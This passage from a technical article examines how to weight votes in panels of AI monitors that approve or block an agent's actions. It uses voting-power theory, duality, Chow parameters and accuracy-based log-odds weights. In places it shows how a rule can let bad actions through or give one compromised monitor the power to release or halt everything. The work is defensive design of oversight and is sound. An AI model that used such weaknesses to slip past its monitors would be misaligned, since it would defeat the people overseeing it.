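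Now suppose the target is (0.75, 0.25, 0, ..., 0). Two monitors on their own can only have the distributions (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and the target is at least 0.5 away from each. Kurz and Napel set ε to 1/18 and distinguish two cases:

- If the minor monitors have at least 1/18 of the influence, they exceed their target by that much, and the two main monitors together fall short by the same amount. The total deviation is at least 1/9.
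- If the minor monitors have less, the theorem says that the distribution is within 7/18 of a two-monitor distribution. That leaves a distance of at least 1/2 − 7/18 = 1/9 from the target.

Therefore, no approval rule, weighted or unweighted, comes closer than 1/9 for any number of monitors. Kurz (2014), in *The Inverse Problem for Power Distributions in Committees*, simplified the theorem's bound to (2k + 2)ε, which is slightly stronger. With ε = 1/16, the same argument gives a distance of at least 1/8.

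The actual distance appears to be about three times as large. In his 2012 calculations, Kurz found that it is at least 14/37, or about 0.378, for weighted and complete rules with up to 16 monitors, and for all approval rules with up to 11. (His printed value for 15 and 16 monitors is slightly below 14/37, but the rule he lists for them has a distance of 0.378384, slightly above it.) He conjectures a formula for panels of every size, and 14/37 is its limit.

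At that distance, 19 percentage points of influence go to the wrong monitors, and even the nearest rule may be useless to the designer. For five monitors, that rule is [5; 4, 1, 1, 1, 1], which gives the first monitor 78.9% and each of the others 5.3%, although the second was supposed to have 25%. By the Shapley-Shubik index, the smallest distance is 1/3 for every panel size Kurz computed from three monitors upwards, so adding monitors within that range doesn't reduce it. He conjectures that no target for three or more monitors is harder to approximate than this one, by either index.

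In every case where Kurz could calculate which voting rule of any kind came nearest to the chosen influence, a weighted rule came just as close, so the remaining error did not come from using weights.

In a 2014 study, Kurz extended the theorem to several other indices, including the Holler-Packel index. He also proved that no such theorem holds for the Johnston index, which divides the credit for each approving set equally among the monitors whose approval it needs. He left open whether the theorem holds for the Shapley-Shubik index.

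Alon and Edelman point out that if a designer cares about groups of monitors instead of single ones, a rule can divide influence among large enough groups in almost any proportion. For example, if a panel has three monitors of one kind and one of another, each with a weight of 1, then each monitor has a quarter of the influence and the first group has three quarters. But if those three monitors run on the same model and always agree, they act as a single voter. They then have all the influence under a quota of 2 or 3 and half of it under a quota of 1 or 4, which are the only ways to divide influence between two monitors.

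Targets that spread influence more evenly are much easier to approximate. Kurz applied the square-root principle to the largest countries of the European Union. These are the smallest total deviations by the Shapley-Shubik index:

| Countries | Any rule | Complete rules | Weighted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0690 | 0.0690 | 0.0690 |
| 6 | 0.0419 | 0.0540 | 0.0540 |
| 7 | 0.0239 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |
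| 9 | not calculated | 0.0069 | 0.0069 |
| 10 | not calculated | 0.0037 | 0.0054 |
| 11 | not calculated | 0.0013 | 0.0036 |

With seven countries, the unavoidable loss is 0.024, and using weighted rules adds 0.014. Together these move less than two percentage points of influence, which is small in practice. The deviation of weighted rules falls quickly as the panel grows.

### Using the target as weights

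Several mathematical results justify using the target as weights in large panels. Abraham Neyman proved in 1982 that influence measured by the Shapley-Shubik index approaches the distribution of weights if the largest weight becomes a vanishing share of the total and the quota stays far enough from zero and from the total. Penrose stated a similar result for the Banzhaf index, in which the ratio of two voters' influence approaches the ratio of their weights under a quota of one half. He did not prove it, and later proofs need extra conditions.

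Limit theorems don't tell a designer how large the error is for a particular panel. Kurz (2018), in *Approximating Power by Weights*, studied error bounds of the form

total deviation ≤ c · Δ / min(q, 1 − q),

where the weights add up to 1, Δ is the largest weight, q is the quota and c is a constant that depends on the index. He proved the bound with c = 4 for every index whose values could themselves serve as weights for the same rule. For the nucleolus, which chooses shares so as to keep the largest shortfall of any approving set as small as possible, c = 2 is enough.

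Neither of the indices used here has this guarantee in general. For the Shapley-Shubik index, Kurz conjectures that the bound holds with c = 5. For the Banzhaf index, the bound fails for quotas other than one half. In his counterexample, half the monitors have weight 2, half have weight 1, and the quota is a fixed share of the total weight. The deviation between weights and influence doesn't go to zero as the panel grows, even though Δ does. It gets close to 1/3 when the quota is near zero or near the total weight, because all monitors then have almost equal influence.

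Even where the bound holds, it is too loose to be much use for a panel of five. The largest of five weights is at least 0.2, and the smaller of q and 1 − q is at most 0.5, so the bound is at least 0.4 · c. That is 0.8 for the nucleolus and 2 for the conjectured Shapley-Shubik constant, and no two distributions can differ by more than 2. To guarantee a total deviation of at most 0.1 with a quota of one half, a panel needs at least 40 monitors if c is 2 and at least 100 if c is 5. A better proof could lower the constant, but Kurz shows that the bound can't shrink faster than Δ / min(q, 1 − q) for any index. This is because very different weights can describe the same rule, and the influence distribution can't be close to all of them.

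Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski improved the shortcut for the Banzhaf index by choosing the quota to suit the weights:

q* = 1/2 + 1/2 · √(w1² + ... + wn²).

If every vote is a coin toss, the total approving weight in a large panel roughly follows a bell curve with mean 1/2 and a standard deviation equal to the second term of the formula. A monitor of weight w has a swing when the others' total falls in an interval of width w just below the quota. The quota is one standard deviation above the mean, where the bell curve is nearly straight, so the chance that their total falls in that interval is almost proportional to w.

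Four monitors are too few for this approximation. For the target (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), q* is 0.774, which corresponds to a quota of 8 with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The deviation from the target is 0.2, compared with 0.133 for a quota of one half.

That target is an exception, though. Kurz and Napel tried every target whose shares are whole percentages and calculated the average total deviation by the Banzhaf index:

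| Monitors | Nearest weighted rule | Target as weights, quota 1/2 | Target as weights, quota q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.228 | 0.555 | 0.434 |
| 4 | 0.162 | 0.509 | 0.370 |
| 5 | 0.114 | 0.448 | 0.312 |
| 6 | 0.079 | 0.389 | 0.263 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.338 | 0.224 |

For five monitors, the shortcut with a quota of one half misplaces 22 percentage points of influence on average, compared with 6 for the best weighted rule. One reason is that a monitor with a target of 51% gets all the influence, since it can approve alone and the others can't approve without it. The higher quota avoids some of these cases, but its average deviation is still more than twice the smallest possible. A designer with a small panel should therefore search for better weights.

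### Searching for better weights

For a small panel, the most reliable method is to list all weighted rules, calculate their distributions and choose the rule whose distribution is nearest the target. This guarantees the best answer, and the designer can reuse the list for other targets. With five monitors there are only 57 different Banzhaf distributions, and Kurz and Napel's program compared them with all 46,262 five-monitor targets in less than a second.

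The method becomes impractical at around nine monitors, where there are nearly a billion weighted rules to check. *Evaluation and Improvement of Laruelle-Widgrén Inverse Banzhaf Approximation* (de Nijs and Wilmer, 2012) gives the running time of one such search as on the order of 2^(n² + 3n) steps. A designer who stops the search early has the best rule found so far, but doesn't know how much better the unchecked rules might be.

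Iterative methods start with initial weights and adjust them repeatedly. Annick Laruelle and Mika Widgrén's version uses the target shares as the initial weights. In each round, it calculates each monitor's Banzhaf index and divides it by the monitor's target share. It then divides the monitor's weight by the result. This raises the weight of monitors with too little influence and lowers the weight of those with too much. Each round takes little compute if the program can calculate the index quickly.

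For the four-monitor target, the method moves away from the best distribution. With a fixed quota of 0.5, the starting weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 already give that distribution, (5/12, 1/4, 1/4, 1/12). Monitors 2 and 4 have slightly too little influence, so the method raises their weights. The first round gives weights of 0.384, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.12, which still define the same rule. The second gives 0.369, 0.432, 0.128 and 0.144. Monitor 2 is now the heaviest, and the distribution is (1/4, 5/12, 1/12, 1/4). The total deviation from the target rises from 0.133 to 0.533.

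A program that saves its best result would avoid that loss, but the method would still have to stop if a monitor has no influence, because it would then divide by zero. De Nijs and Wilmer found that the method often fails to improve on its starting weights and can diverge after a few tens of rounds. Their modifications made the results up to 6.5 times better, partly by choosing different starting weights.

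Shaheen Fatima, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings give another iterative method, which measures influence with the Shapley-Shubik index. Each round shifts small amounts of weight from monitors with too much influence to those with too little, and the result never gets worse from one round to the next. Still, none of these methods provides a way to show that its answer is near the best one. Alon and Edelman note that without a bound on how close to the target influence the weights can get, it is hard to know when such an algorithm has run long enough.

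Iterative searches can find weights that come very close to the chosen influence on larger panels. Kurz and Napel ran one on 10,000 random targets for each panel size from 8 to 20. The median total deviation from the target fell from 0.023 with eight monitors to 0.0005 with twenty. The smallest possible deviations could be lower, since the search may have missed better rules.

Integer programming, which Kurz also used for his lower bounds on the worst case, can prove that an answer is the best possible. It can handle somewhat larger panels than listing every rule can, because the solver can exclude many rules at once. The solver keeps a lower bound on the smallest possible deviation as it runs, so a designer who stops early knows how much improvement might still be possible.

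In Kurz's tests, however, the solver's lower bound stayed at or near zero for a long time. He obtained a more useful bound by limiting only how many swings each monitor can have with a given number of other approvals, without requiring a single rule to produce all of those counts. For the six largest EU countries, this bound is 0.025, while the nearest rule of any kind has a deviation of 0.042.

The running time also rises steeply with the number of countries, from 29 minutes for ten to 69 hours for eleven. The restriction to complete rules can save much of this time. For seven countries, the solver took 16 hours to find the nearest rule of any kind but less than half a second to find the nearest complete one.

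Anindya De, Ilias Diakonikolas and Rocco Servedio designed an approximation algorithm with a proven guarantee. According to Kurz, algorithms of this kind reach a chosen accuracy in time polynomial in the number of voters, multiplied by a factor that depends on the accuracy. They are useful for panels with hundreds of voters, where neither a complete list nor an integer program is feasible. For a panel of five, the list of 57 distributions gives the exact answer at once. Some loss is unavoidable, so for a target such as (0.75, 0.25, 0, ..., 0) even a perfect algorithm would return a rule whose influence distribution is far from the target.

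## Rules with equal influence that decide differently

Five monitors have equal influence whether all of them must approve an action or one approval is enough. In Li and Hai's illustration, though, the first rule lets 0.1% of bad actions run and the second lets 76.3% run. A program that searches only for a rule with a chosen influence distribution could return either.

### A rule and its dual

Each of these two rules is the dual of the other. *Bounds for the diameter of the weight polytope* (2018) defines the dual as the rule under which a set of monitors can approve exactly when the monitors outside the set cannot approve under the original rule. So a set can approve under the dual if it could block under the original. For example, if the original rule requires every monitor to approve, any single monitor can block, so any single monitor can approve under the dual.

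A rule and its dual always have the same swing counts. Suppose monitor i has a swing under the original rule when the set S of other monitors approves, so S alone is not enough but S with i is. Let T be the monitors that are neither in S nor i itself. Under the dual:

- T with i is enough, because the monitors outside it are S, which was not enough originally.
- T alone is not enough, because the monitors outside it are S with i, which was enough originally.

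Monitor i therefore has a swing under the dual when T approves. Different sets S give different sets T, and the same argument leads back from T to S, so i has the same number of swings under both rules. The Banzhaf indices are therefore equal. In the Shapley-Shubik index, a swing with s other approvals counts for s! · (n − s − 1)! / n!. T has n − s − 1 members, and replacing s with that number only swaps the two factorials, so these indices are equal too.

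The dual of a weighted rule has the same weights, and if these are whole numbers with total W, its quota is W − q + 1, where q is the original quota. Each monitor has the same influence under a rule as under its dual. For example, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the rules with quotas of 4 and 7 are duals, which is why both missed the target in the previous section by the same amount. Some rules are their own duals, such as a majority vote in a panel of five or [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], but the dual of any other weighted rule is a different rule with identical influence.

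Pairing each set of monitors with its complement, the set of all the other monitors, shows why. Napel points out that a monitor's swings equal the number of approving sets that include it minus the number that do not. Every monitor belongs to exactly one set of each pair, so a pair in which the rule approves both sets adds one to each monitor's count and subtracts one again. A pair in which it approves neither adds nothing. Only pairs with exactly one approving set affect the swing counts, and the Shapley-Shubik amounts cancel in the same way. The dual decides those pairs as the original does, but it rejects both sets where the original approved both and approves both where the original rejected both. Switching from unanimity to its dual, which needs only one approval, changes 15 of the 16 pairs that five monitors form.

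### The power to prevent and the power to initiate

The sociologist James Coleman proposed measures in 1971 that distinguish a rule from its dual. He divided a monitor's swings by two different totals:

- power to prevent action = (swings of i) / (number of approving sets)
- power to initiate action = (swings of i) / (number of non-approving sets)

If every vote is a coin toss, Coleman's first measure is the probability that monitor i could have stopped an action that the panel approved. The second is the probability that it could have released an action that the panel blocked. The third, the "power of a collectivity to act", describes the whole panel. *Voting in the European Union* defines it as the share of all sets of monitors that are approving sets.

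For five monitors of equal weight, the Banzhaf index is 20% under every quota, but Coleman's measures change:

| Quota | Approving sets, out of 32 | Power to act | Each monitor's power to prevent | Each monitor's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 96.9% | 0.03 | 1 |
| 2 | 26 | 81.3% | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 16 | 50% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 6 | 18.8% | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 1 | 3.1% | 1 | 0.03 |

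The last two columns mirror each other because the dual has as many approving sets as the original has non-approving ones. A monitor with a power to prevent of 1 has a veto, and one with a power to initiate of 1 can approve alone.

These measures also explain an odd result from the section on measuring influence. When the quota in [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1] rises to 5, the heavy monitor gains a veto, yet its Banzhaf index falls from 63.6% to 47.8%. Its power to prevent rises from 0.88 to 1, and its power to initiate falls from 0.88 to 0.52. The monitor can now block any approval but has more trouble getting anything approved, and the Banzhaf index combines the two changes into one number.

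Napel calls Coleman's two measures inessential rescalings of the Banzhaf index. That is right within a single rule, because each measure divides every monitor's swings by the same number. The divisor changes between rules, and this change distinguishes a strict rule from a permissive one. Dividing the results by their sum cancels the divisor and gives the Banzhaf index again, so a designer has to leave Coleman's measures unnormalised. *On the Coleman Indices of Voting Power* (Barua, Chakravarty and Roy, 2007) examines how the two measures are related. It follows directly from the definitions that their harmonic mean is the raw Banzhaf index.

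Political scientists have mostly used the measures for bodies with high quotas. *The use of Coleman's power indices* (Leech, 2002) applies them to the choice of voting rules for the International Monetary Fund and the EU Council of Ministers. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) uses them only for the election of the Greek president, which needs 60% of the votes, because both measures equal the raw Banzhaf index when the quota is one half. For gates, the measures are just as informative at low quotas, where one compromised monitor may be able to release an action.

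### A nearest match that turns approval into a veto

Kurz prints an example in which this matters. He takes his worst case for the Shapley-Shubik total deviation, in which monitor 1 alone, monitor 2 with monitor 3 or 4, or any four of the seven monitors can approve, and adds an eighth monitor that has no influence. As the best possible weighted match, he gives

[84; 38, 27, 19, 16, 9, 9, 3, 0].

In this rule, monitors 2 to 8 have a total weight of 83, one short of the quota, so monitor 1 has a veto. It can no longer approve alone, because its weight is only 38.

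All the weights add up to 121, so the dual has a quota of 121 − 84 + 1 = 38. With that quota monitor 1 can again approve alone. Both weighted rules reduce monitor 1's share of the influence from 50.2% to 46.9% and raise the shares of monitors 2 and 3 by 1.7 points each, and all other shares stay the same. The total deviation is 0.0667 in either case. The decisions, however, are very different:

| Rule | Approving sets, out of 256 | Vote patterns decided differently from the original | Monitor 1's power to prevent | Monitor 1's power to initiate |
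|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 190 | – | 0.35 | 1 |
| Weighted, quota 84 | 56 | 134 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Weighted, quota 38 | 200 | 14 | 0.28 | 1 |

With a quota of 84, the weighted rule disagrees with the original on more than half of all vote patterns. An attacker who controls monitor 1 could release any action under the original rule. Under the weighted rule, the attacker could not release anything without help, but could halt all of the agent's work.

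Kurz's result is still correct, since he compares only influence distributions and says so. A designer who uses his method can avoid the reversal by also calculating the dual quota, which takes one subtraction, and then doing one count of approving sets to choose the rule with the more suitable number.

The better of the two still makes 14 mistakes. It approves with support from monitor 2 and any two of monitors 5, 6 and 7, or from monitors 3 and 4 and any one of those three, and the original rejects in all these cases. It also rejects when the support comes from monitors 4, 5, 6 and 7, whose combined weight is only 37, though the original approves. That makes seven differences among the first seven monitors, and each occurs twice because the eighth monitor can vote either way.

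### Identical influence with two different decisions

A weighted rule can match another rule's influence distribution exactly, with the quota on the right side, and still make a different decision in a case the designer cares about. For example, a rule that requires three approvals from six monitors, including at least one from strong models 1 and 2, has the same swing counts, (15, 15, 7, 7, 7, 7), as the weighted rule [4; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1].

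The original rule has 37 approving sets out of 64. The weighted rule has those 37 and two more. One is {1, 2}, which contains both strong models but only two approvals, and the other is {3, 4, 5, 6}, which contains all four cheap models and no strong one.

The swing counts match because these two sets are complements. Adding {1, 2} to the approving sets gives monitors 1 and 2 one more swing each and takes one from each of the others. Adding {3, 4, 5, 6} does the reverse, so the changes cancel. A designer who looked only at the indices would find no difference between the rules, but the weighted rule drops the requirement for a strong model when all the cheap ones agree.

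The dual, [5; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1], again has the same swing counts. It rejects both of the disputed sets, but also the 12 sets that consist of one strong model and two cheap ones. With independent monitors and the approval rates from Li and Hai's illustration, the error rates are:

| Rule | Approving sets | Extra approvals | Extra rejections | Unsafe approvals | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
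| Original | 37 | – | – | 14.1% | 5.0% |
| [4; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1] | 39 | 2 | 0 | 16.3% | 3.2% |
| [5; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1] | 25 | 0 | 12 | 6.2% | 9.9% |

All three rules have the same influence distribution, but the unsafe-approval rate ranges from 6.2% to 16.3%. Most of the 2.2 points that the first weighted rule adds come from {1, 2}, because four independent cheap models rarely all approve a bad action while both strong ones reject it. This happens more often if the cheap models tend to fail together.

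### What identifies a weighted rule

The six-monitor rules have different numbers of approving sets. According to a theorem that C.-K. Chow published in 1961, this number and the swing counts together identify a weighted rule, since no other rule, with or without weights, matches it on both.

*Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem* (De, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2012) gives a short proof that is easy to restate for voting. Suppose a weighted rule with quota q and some other rule share all these numbers. For each monitor i, the number of approving sets that include i minus the number that don't is then the same under both rules, and so is the sum of the two. Each monitor therefore belongs to equally many approving sets under both rules.

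We can list the sets that only the weighted rule approves and, separately, the sets that only the other rule approves. The two lists have the same length and contain each monitor equally often, so they have the same total weight. But every set in the first list weighs at least q and every set in the second weighs less than q, so if the lists were not empty, their totals would differ. Such lists would form a trade, which a weighted rule cannot have, so both lists must be empty and the rules are identical.

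The theorem implies that a weighted rule can never match both the swing counts and the number of approving sets of a rule without weights. In the six-monitor example, the swing counts match exactly, so the number of approving sets must differ. One rule has 37 and the other has 39. A monitor's swing count is twice the number of approving sets it belongs to, minus the total number of approving sets. Because the swing counts here are odd, both totals must also be odd, so they differ by at least two.

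Rules for four monitors show the same thing. Each of the following gives every monitor three swings:

| Rule | Has weights | Approving sets, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| [3; 1, 1, 1, 1] | yes | 5 |
| Pair-or-pair rule | no | 7 |
| Invoice rule | no | 9 |
| [2; 1, 1, 1, 1] | yes | 11 |

The theorem applies only if at least one of the two rules is weighted. The pair-or-pair rule approves when monitors 1 and 2 both approve or when 3 and 4 both do. A rule that pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 has the same swing counts and the same number of approving sets, seven, but it decides differently. If neither rule is weighted, a designer can't rely on these numbers and has to compare the lists of approving sets directly.

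Voting theorists rediscovered Chow's theorem in the 1970s, according to De and colleagues, who prove a version that also covers gates that decide some vote patterns at random. It covers them because the second rule may assign each pattern any value between certain rejection and certain approval. Kurz notes that counting the approving sets to which each of the n monitors belongs is enough to identify a weighted rule among weighted rules. In the six-monitor example, each strong model belongs to 26 approving sets under the original rule and 27 under its weighted match, while each cheap model belongs to 22 under the original and 23 under the match. These counts would summarize a panel better than its swing counts, since they distinguish a weighted rule from its dual.

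The theorem also gives a way to find the rule. De and colleagues set up a linear program with one variable for each vote pattern and n + 1 equations, one for the balance of approving and non-approving sets and one for each monitor's swings. If these values come from a weighted rule, that rule is the only solution, so the solver must return it. A second linear program then finds its weights. For six monitors, the first program has only 64 variables. *Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (2020) studies the harder problem in which only some of the values are known, as when the designer has targets for only a few monitors.

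### When the numbers nearly match

Chow's theorem applies only to exact matches, but a designer will usually have approximate ones. The easy direction is that two rules that differ on few vote patterns have similar swing counts, because each changed pattern alters any monitor's count by at most one.

For the other direction, researchers compare two rules by Chow's numbers, which are the raw Banzhaf index of each monitor and, for the whole panel, the share of approving sets minus the share of non-approving ones. The Chow distance ε is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two rules' n + 1 numbers. The distance in decisions, D, is twice the share of vote patterns on which the rules disagree. In the six-monitor example, both rules give each monitor the same raw index, and the panel's number changes from 10/64 to 14/64, so ε is 1/16. The rules disagree on 2 of the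 64 vote patterns, so D is also 1/16.

Ryan O'Donnell and Rocco Servedio proved a bound on D that doesn't depend on the number of monitors. If one of the rules is weighted, D is at most about 1/√log(1/ε), leaving out smaller factors. De and colleagues improved this to

D ≤ 2^(−c · (log(1/ε))^(1/3)),

where c is a positive constant that they don't specify. Earlier bounds by Paul Goldberg and others had weakened as the number of monitors grew.

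If the unstated constants were 1 and the logarithms had base 2, guaranteeing that D is at most 1/8 would require ε to be below 2^−64 under the older bound and below 2^−27, or about one in 134 million, under the newer one. For six monitors, two rules with different numbers always have an ε of at least 1/32. A small panel's match is therefore either exact or far too rough for these theorems to give a useful bound. The theorems matter mainly for large panels and for machine learning, where there can be thousands of inputs.

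The slow convergence is partly unavoidable. De and colleagues prove that no bound of the form D ≤ ε^c can hold for all weighted rules, however small the constant c. *Degree-d Chow Parameters Robustly Determine Degree-d PTFs (and Algorithmic Applications)* (2018) still described their bound as the best known and close to the limit. The 2018 paper also extends the result to rules that give weights to groups of up to d monitors. The pair-or-pair rule is of this kind, with d = 2, because each complete pair has weight 1 and the quota is 1.

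### Counting the misjudged vote patterns

In a small panel, similar influence distributions are weak evidence that two rules make similar decisions, so it is better to compare the decisions directly. Einy and Haimanko define the misclassified share δ of a rule as the smallest share of vote patterns on which a weighted rule decides differently from it. This share is zero exactly when the rule is itself a weighted rule.

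Maria Albareda-Sambola, Xavier Molinero and Salvador Roura proposed a closely related measure, the outlier value, in *Weightedness measures from inequality systems* (2025). It is one of four measures that they derive from optimisation problems. Einy and Haimanko describe it as the number of sets whose conditions have to be dropped before some choice of weights satisfies the rest. An integer program finds it by giving each set a variable that is 1 if the program may ignore that set's condition and 0 otherwise, and minimising the sum of these variables. If the program can relax each condition far enough, the outlier value divided by 2^n equals δ.

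No weights reproduce the six-monitor rule exactly, so δ is at least 1/64. The weighted rule [5; 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1] achieves this minimum. It approves {1, 2}, which the original rejects, and makes the same decision as the original on the other 63 patterns. As in the original, the four cheap models can't approve anything without a strong one, because their weights add up to only 4 and the quota is 5.

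This rule matches the influence distribution less closely than [4; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1]. A strong model has 28.6% of the influence instead of 25.9%, and a cheap one has 10.7% instead of 12.1%. The total deviation is 0.108, more than the largest loss in Kurz's tables for complete rules of seven or eight monitors. Yet most designers would surely prefer this rule, since its only change is that two strong models can approve without a third vote. Minimising the distance in influence selects [4; 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1] instead, which makes the more dangerous mistake.

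### How far the weights overlap

Einy and Haimanko's other measure, introduced in the section on computed losses, is the weight overlap, which is how much the heaviest rejected set outweighs the lightest approving one. A rule can have a tiny overlap and still get individual patterns wrong. The six-monitor rule has an overlap of zero. With weights of 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, its heaviest rejected sets and lightest approving sets all weigh 4, so no quota can separate them.

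Einy and Haimanko bounded the overlap by (log2 d + 2)/m for rules that pass the pair test, with d kinds of monitors and at least m of each. Their proof describes each set of monitors by how many of each kind it contains. If two of these combinations are each enough for approval, the pair test implies that their average, rounded up, is also enough. Similarly, the average of two rejected combinations, rounded down, is also rejected. The approving and rejected combinations therefore form two nearly convex regions, which a weighted sum can separate except for a small rounding error. This error is a limited number of monitors of each kind, so it matters less as m grows.

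For the misclassified share of the same rules, they prove

δ ≤ (√(2d/π) · (log2 d + 2) + 1.12) / √m.

With three kinds of monitors, the bound guarantees a share of at most 10% only when m is at least about 3,700. With ten monitors of each kind, the bound is above 1, so it is uninformative.

Actual rules can be much closer. In one family that Einy and Haimanko construct, the monitors form three equally large groups, with weights of 20, 15 and 12 per monitor. An action runs if the approving weight is exactly 59 or at least 61. A total of 60 is not enough, yet the rule passes the pair test. With five monitors in each group, the smallest possible overlap is 1/235. The weighted rule with a quota of 59 decides differently only when the total is exactly 60, which happens in 16 of 32,768 vote patterns. The family shows that the overlap can stay positive in panels of any size and can shrink as slowly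 as 1/m, so the bound has the right order of growth. Einy and Haimanko report that all the published rules they know of that pass the pair test without having weights have an overlap of zero. They also found rules with a positive overlap for as few as nine monitors.

*On α-roughly weighted games* (Freixas and Kurz, 2012) gives a less favourable result for a larger class of rules. It uses α, the ratio of the heaviest rejected set's weight to the lightest approving set's weight. Over all rules for n monitors, the largest α is at least about n/4 and at most n/3. Among complete rules, the largest α grows at least in proportion to √n, even with only two kinds of monitors.

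The two studies don't contradict each other, because any rule with only two kinds of monitors that passes the pair test has weights, and Freixas and Kurz's examples fail the test. The difference between the measures matters less, though it can be important for permissive rules. In the family with weights of 20, 15 and 12, any six approvals are enough however large the panel is. As the panel grows, the decisive sets' share of the total weight approaches zero, so the overlap does too, while α stays at 60/59.

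Most of the rules a designer of AI panels would want to replace fall outside Einy and Haimanko's guarantee. The invoice rule and the six-monitor rule both fail the pair test. For panels of this size, the integer program for the misclassified share is more useful than any general bound, and a designer can adapt it to allow only acceptable mistakes. If the weighted rule may not approve anything the six-monitor rule rejects, then {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6} can't both remain approving sets, because they trade into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}, which the six-monitor rule rejects. There are six such pairs, so the weighted rule has to reject at least six more vote patterns. The rule [9; 5, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2] rejects exactly six by treating the strong models unequally, with 36.2% of the influence for monitor 1 and 15.5% for monitor 2.

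## When a weighted vote is the most accurate rule

So far, weights have served to reproduce the influence or decisions of some other rule. Weights can also be chosen for accuracy. If the monitors err independently and the designer knows how accurate each one is, no rule makes fewer mistakes than a suitable weighted vote.

### Weights from accuracies

Suppose that good and bad actions are equally common, that both kinds of error do equal harm, and that monitor i votes correctly with probability p_i on either kind of action. Its approval is then p_i / (1 − p_i) times as likely for a good action as for a bad one. This factor is 9 when p_i is 0.9 and 7/3 when p_i is 0.7. The same factor applies to a rejection, with good and bad swapped.

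If the monitors err independently, the probability of a whole vote pattern is the product of the probabilities of the single votes, so the factors multiply. The action is more likely to be good than bad when the approving monitors' factors have a larger product than the rejecting monitors' factors. Logarithms turn the products into sums. The gate should therefore approve when the approving monitors hold at least half of the total weight, with

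w_i = log(p_i / (1 − p_i)).

This weight is called the log-odds of the monitor being right. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, because changing it multiplies all the weights by the same number. A gate with these weights picks the more likely answer for every vote pattern, so no other rule can be more accurate.

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the result in 1982. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) illustrates it with five voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The best single voter is right 90% of the time, and a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time. A vote with log-odds weights is right 92.7% of the time, because the two strong voters decide the outcome when they agree, and a majority of the three weak voters decides it when the strong voters disagree.

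In that example a strong voter's weight is 5.4 times a weak one's, but the rule is equivalent to [5; 3, 3, 1, 1, 1], which gives a strong voter only twice the influence by the Banzhaf index (28.6% against 14.3%). Shapley and Grofman stress that a voter's weight depends only on its own accuracy, while its influence depends on the other voters in the group, so the same voter can be a dictator in one group and have no influence in another.

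### Three monitors

For example, if three monitors have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, their weights, using natural logarithms, are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The first monitor outweighs the other two together, so the best rule follows it alone, and removing the other two would not change the result. This rule is right 90% of the time, compared with 86.8% for a majority vote.

If the first monitor's accuracy is 0.8 instead, its weight falls to 1.39 and the other two together can outvote it. A plain majority vote is then the most accurate rule, at 82.6%, and each monitor has a third of the influence.

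The first monitor decides the outcome alone once its factor exceeds 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 84.5%. At that point its share of the influence jumps from a third to all of it. The choice between the two rules barely affects accuracy near this threshold. With a first monitor at 85%, a majority vote is right 84.7% of the time, 0.3 percentage points less than the first monitor alone. With a first monitor at 90%, the gap is 3.2 points.

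So the most accurate weights can create the single point of failure that a limit on influence is meant to prevent. Whether a few points of accuracy justify that risk depends on how likely an attacker is to capture the strong monitor, and log-odds weights don't include that probability.

### Unequal error rates and unequal costs

Real monitors are rarely equally good at recognising good and bad actions. Let u_i be monitor i's unsafe-approval rate and f_i its false-block rate. An approval is now (1 − f_i) / u_i times as likely for a good action as for a bad one, and a rejection is (1 − u_i) / f_i times as likely for a bad action as for a good one. The weight combines the two:

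w_i = log((1 − f_i) / u_i) + log((1 − u_i) / f_i).

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an equivalent form of this formula. Two monitors with the same average error can have different weights. A monitor that approves 20% of bad actions and blocks 20% of good ones has a weight of 2.77, while one that approves 35% of bad actions but blocks only 5% of good ones has a weight of 3.56. The second monitor's approval is weak evidence, multiplying the odds that an action is good by 2.7, but its rejection multiplies the odds that the action is bad by 13.

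Costs leave the weights alone and move the quota. If κ is again the odds that an action is bad multiplied by the relative harm of an unsafe approval, the quota is

q = log κ + the sum of log((1 − u_i) / f_i) over all monitors.

For the five monitors in Li and Hai's illustration, this formula gives the same ranges of κ as the first section. It also shows that when the heavy monitor approves 95% of good actions and 5% of bad ones, no rule is more accurate than [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1] for κ between about 0.46 and 1.15.

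Moving the quota changes the influence distribution too. Here are the best rules for the monitors with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7:

| κ | Best rule | Unsafe approvals | False blocks | Monitor 1's Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.11 | [1; 1, 1, 1] | 55.9% | 0.9% | 33.3% |
| 0.11 to 0.60 | [2; 2, 1, 1] | 18.1% | 5.1% | 60% |
| 0.60 to 1.65 | [1; 1, 0, 0] | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 1.65 to 9 | [3; 2, 1, 1] | 5.1% | 18.1% | 60% |
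| 9 to 49 | [3; 1, 1, 1] | 0.9% | 55.9% | 33.3% |

Outside these ranges the gate should approve or block everything, regardless of the panel's votes. A simple majority is not in the table, so for these monitors it is never the most accurate choice, however serious each kind of error is. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* (1984) treats the same question more generally, relating the choice between simple majority, rule by one expert and a biased or qualified majority to the voters' competence and the decision maker's preferences.

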